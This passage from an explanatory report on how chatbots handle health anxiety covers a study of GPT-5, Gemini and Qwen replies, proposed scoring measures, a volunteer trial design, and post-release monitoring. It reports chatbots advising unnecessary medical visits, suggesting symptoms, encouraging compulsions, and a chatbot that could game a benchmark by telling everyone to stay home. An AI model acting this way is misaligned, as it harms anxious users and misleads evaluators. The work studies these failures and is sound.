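On a scale for reassurance loops, the ranking would probably reverse. It is debatable which reply was better for her, since she had already arranged to see a doctor and had asked for comfort rather than exercises. But a developer who trained a chatbot to score well on advice restraint could teach it to reassure people without limit. Huang and colleagues picked this scenario because the gap was unusually large. Across 30 scenarios, mostly unrelated to health, GPT-5 scored 2.44 points lower on average, and an instruction to listen rather than advise more than made up that difference.

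*Reassurance Robots* (2026) collected posts from people with OCD. One person described ChatGPT refusing to answer any more questions seeking reassurance, while another said a chatbot had encouraged their compulsions.

### Whether chatbots recognise health anxiety

Guo, Du and colleagues (2025) tested health anxiety most directly in *The Pitfalls of Over-Alignment*. They asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Qwen 21 questions that drew on the fears of two of the researchers, who had or used to have OCD. In one, a user who isn't sure whether a passing dog touched them asks about rabies. One of the researchers then labelled each reply with whichever of 11 tags applied, without being shown which chatbot had written it.

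| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 | Qwen-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised possible anxiety | 33% | 38% | 43% |
| Offered help with anxiety | 0% | 24% | 24% |
| Recommended an unnecessary medical visit | 52% | 19% | 0% |
| Advised watching for symptoms of an unlikely illness | 24% | 14% | 14% |

Of all the measures in these tests, the tag in the last row comes closest to measuring suggested symptoms, and Guo and colleagues' definition of it mentions nocebo effects. But when a second person labelled ten of the replies, the two raters' agreement on this tag was barely better than chance (a kappa of 0.09, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). At least one of them used it for five of the replies, but both used it for only one.

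The percentages also come from single replies to 21 questions, so they are very imprecise. The researchers chose not to test for too little caution, and a chatbot that told everyone not to worry would have scored well on most of the tags.

### Four possible measures

The four measures below are proposals that would themselves need testing. All rely on things scorers can count or compare, because the raters in Guo and colleagues' test disagreed about whether advice to monitor symptoms was excessive.

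*New symptoms per reply* is the number of symptoms the chatbot is the first to mention in the conversation, divided by its number of replies. Before the test, physicians would list the warning signs that a safe reply to each case must cover. Scorers would count these separately so a chatbot couldn't improve its score by leaving them out.

*Framing shift* is the difference in urgency between a chatbot's answers to a fearful and a neutral version of the same case. Testers could also compare the stated likelihood of the feared illness, using a ratio because a rise from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 is tenfold but less than a tenth of a percentage point. They should run each version several times, because chatbots often answer identical questions differently.

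*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) is a partial precedent for this measure. Simulated patients described 100 cases accurately, with exaggerated fear, with too little concern or with a fixed self-diagnosis, and the study measured the chatbot's estimate of urgency after each message. The larger models could often identify how a patient was distorting the story but did not reliably correct for it. All seven models were older, freely downloadable ones, so the error rates are out of date. The fearful patients also exaggerated their symptoms, and a chatbot should take a report of "the worst pain ever" into account. Measuring the effect of framing alone requires keeping the reported facts the same, as Manoranjan and colleagues did in their test of belief adoption.

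*Trend* is the average change in urgency from one reply to the next while the user repeats a fear without adding any facts. It should be close to zero.

*Repeated reassurance* is the share of repeat requests containing no new facts that the chatbot answers by reassuring the user again. Briefly referring to its earlier answer and asking whether anything has changed would not count. In the ChatGPT records that Pan and colleagues analysed, the chatbot moved from checking for danger to reassurance 27 times and in the opposite direction only three times. A move to reassurance would be reasonable if the user had just supplied facts that ruled out the danger, so scorers would need to read the user's messages as well as the replies.

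In an invented example, a tester gives a chatbot a neutral and a fearful version of the headache case. In the fearful version, the man asks about a tumour four times but reports nothing new after his first message. The tester scores the urgency of the chatbot's advice as 0 for staying at home, 1 for a routine appointment, 2 for an appointment within two days and 3 for an emergency.

| Reply | Urgency, neutral version | Urgency, fearful version | New symptoms, fearful version | Reassures him again, fearful version |
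|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | – |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | Yes |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 | No |

In the fearful version, the chatbot names 6 new symptoms in 4 replies, or 1.5 per reply. Average urgency is 1.5 in the fearful version and 0 in the neutral one, so the framing shift is 1.5. Urgency rises by one level over three steps, so the trend is a third of a level per reply. The chatbot reassures the man again after two of his three repeat requests, or 67%. It repeatedly comforts him while advising him to see a doctor sooner, although his headache hasn't changed.

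### Why the test needs emergencies

A chatbot could get perfect scores on the first three measures by telling everyone to stay at home. It could also pass the fourth by telling anyone who asked again that its answer was the same and asking whether anything had changed. If all the test cases were harmless, this chatbot would rank first, even though its advice would be dangerous for people who needed care.

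A test that includes a few emergencies should report results for them separately from the harmless cases, because a single average can hide missed emergencies. With 95 harmless cases and five emergencies, a chatbot that always recommended staying at home would be right 95% of the time and miss every emergency. The test should fail any chatbot that misses too many emergencies, however calm its other replies are.

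A test made up only of emergencies would be misleading, because a chatbot could pass it by sending everyone to hospital. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* also included milder cases, and found that chatbots detected emergencies well but tended to rate the other cases as more urgent than they were.

Cases could also come in pairs that differ by one decisive fact. For example, a headache could come on gradually in one version and become severe within seconds in the other, which can be a sign of bleeding in the brain. The chatbot's advice should be much more urgent in the second version, but its urgency should hardly change if only the patient's tone is different. Some of the patients with emergencies should sound frightened, because a chatbot that learned to discount fear might also dismiss a frightened person who was having a stroke.

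### A trial with people

Finding out whether a chatbot's words change what people feel would take an experiment. Researchers could give volunteers a mild, short-lived sensation, for example by asking them to breathe fast as Jungmann and colleagues did, and then randomly assign them to one of three groups:

- a mirroring chatbot, which repeats their worries and asks about further symptoms
- a restrained chatbot, which asks an open question, states the odds and gives only the necessary warnings
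- no chatbot, with the time spent writing about their sensations

The third group would write about their sensations instead of waiting, so that all participants pay attention to what they feel. The two chatbots should give the same basic medical facts and take about the same time.

Volunteers would rate their symptoms and current anxiety after the conversation. For the following week, they would record how often they checked their bodies, looked up symptoms or asked a chatbot about them, because reassurance might calm them only briefly.

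Fast breathing causes tingling by itself, so the mirroring chatbot could instead ask a random half of its users about warm ears and the other half about heavy legs. All of them would later rate both sensations. If each half reported more of the sensation it had been asked about, the question would be the likely cause, because the two halves would otherwise have had the same experience. Even then, some users might have noticed or remembered a sensation rather than developed a new one.

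### How many people the trial needs

The number of people depends on how small an effect the researchers want to detect. For a comparison between two groups of equal size, the approximate number in each is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

d is the difference between the groups, measured in standard deviations. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 to 80% *power*, an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. The numerator is about 15.7.

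| Difference to detect (standard deviations) | People per group | Total for three groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63 | 189 |
| 0.3 | 175 | 525 |
| 0.2 | 392 | 1,176 |

The average nocebo effect size in Stein and colleagues' review was 0.50. A chatbot communicates only through words, so its effect could easily be smaller, and a trial with 63 people per group might miss it. With 175 per group, researchers could detect an effect size of 0.3, about 60% of that average.

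These are minimum numbers. If a fifth of the volunteers stopped keeping their records during the week, the researchers would have to recruit about 219 per group to end up with 175. They would need about 233 complete records per group, rather than 175, if they compared all three groups with each other and tightened the significance threshold to allow for three comparisons.

Opposite effects in different people could also cancel out in an average. Guo and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people with high health anxiety felt worse after checking symptoms online, while people with low health anxiety felt relieved. To detect a difference of 0.3 at each level of anxiety, the trial would need 175 people with high anxiety and 175 with low anxiety in every group, or 1,050 people in all.

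Even a trial of that size could not rule out rare harm. If none of the 175 people who used the mirroring chatbot developed a lasting problem, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.7%.

### Consent, debriefing and people at risk

Researchers would need to tell volunteers beforehand that the breathing exercise can make them dizzy, that the chatbot may give misleading or worrying replies, and that they can stop at any time. Telling them that the study tests whether questions cause warm ears would spoil it, because volunteers would then get the suggestion from the consent form. An ethics committee might let researchers withhold that detail until afterwards, but not the risks.

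The researchers should exclude anyone for whom fast breathing could be dangerous, such as people with heart or lung disease or epilepsy and those who are pregnant. They should also exclude people with panic disorder, OCD, severe health anxiety or suicidal thoughts. These exclusions are necessary for safety, but they remove some of the people whom chatbots might harm most. A later study with a clinic could offer such patients the restrained chatbot under supervision, but giving them the mirroring one would be hard to justify.

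Afterwards, the researchers would explain that the breathing caused the sensations and that the chatbot had suggested others on purpose. They should then ask each person what they believe, because patients in Rief and colleagues' study remembered causes as real possibilities even though a doctor had ruled them out.

Debriefing volunteers on the same day would protect them, but it might also prevent the later checking that the trial was meant to measure. Waiting a week would avoid that problem but could leave someone frightened for that week. Immediate debriefing is the safer choice, though the trial would then show only whether volunteers keep checking despite an explanation. The symptom and anxiety ratings would be unaffected, because volunteers would give them before the debriefing.

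### Monitoring after release

A company with millions of users could look for harms too rare to appear in a trial. OpenAI already uses automated monitors to look for factual errors in ChatGPT's health replies, and reported in June 2026 that the share of replies with a flagged error had fallen by 71% in two months. But an error monitor would not flag an accurate sentence about brain tumours or a sensible question about tingling, even if it caused symptoms or anxiety. To detect harm from suggestion, a company would have to track whether the chatbot or the user mentioned each symptom first, whether the user later reported it, and how often the user returned to the same fear without new facts.

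Rare events are difficult to detect reliably. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and warned that small differences in measurement can change such figures a lot. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 of a million health conversations contain a harmful loop. A monitor that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag 900 harmful conversations and 9,990 others, so about 8% of its alerts would be right.

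The monitor would also flag many people who were anxious before they used the chatbot. They ask more questions, report more symptoms and return more often, so they would look like people the chatbot had harmed. Comparing each person with their own past wouldn't solve this, because someone who is getting ill has good reason to ask more often.

A company could avoid much of this problem by giving a more restrained version of its chatbot to a randomly chosen half of its users. Anxious people would be about equally common in both halves, so a difference in repeated checking would probably come from the chatbot. But users of the restrained version might ask less either because they felt calmer or because they found it unhelpful and switched to a competitor. A short survey a few days later could help distinguish these explanations, though the most worried people might be more likely to answer it.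 The company would also need to find out whether anyone had delayed urgent care, which chat records seldom show.

All of this intrudes on users' privacy. To recognise a fear that returns over several weeks, a company has to link a person's health conversations and infer something about their mental state that they may never have disclosed. Guo and colleagues strongly oppose giving AI companies details of users' mental health, and argue that chatbots should instead avoid being overly cautious with any user. Short summaries like those in Microsoft's Copilot study would be less intrusive, but they leave out the wording needed to detect suggestion.

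A company could limit the intrusion by asking permission, deleting the links between conversations after a few weeks, and keeping only totals for large groups. It should be especially careful about letting a label such as "health-anxious" affect later replies, since the label could be wrong and anxious people can become seriously ill too.
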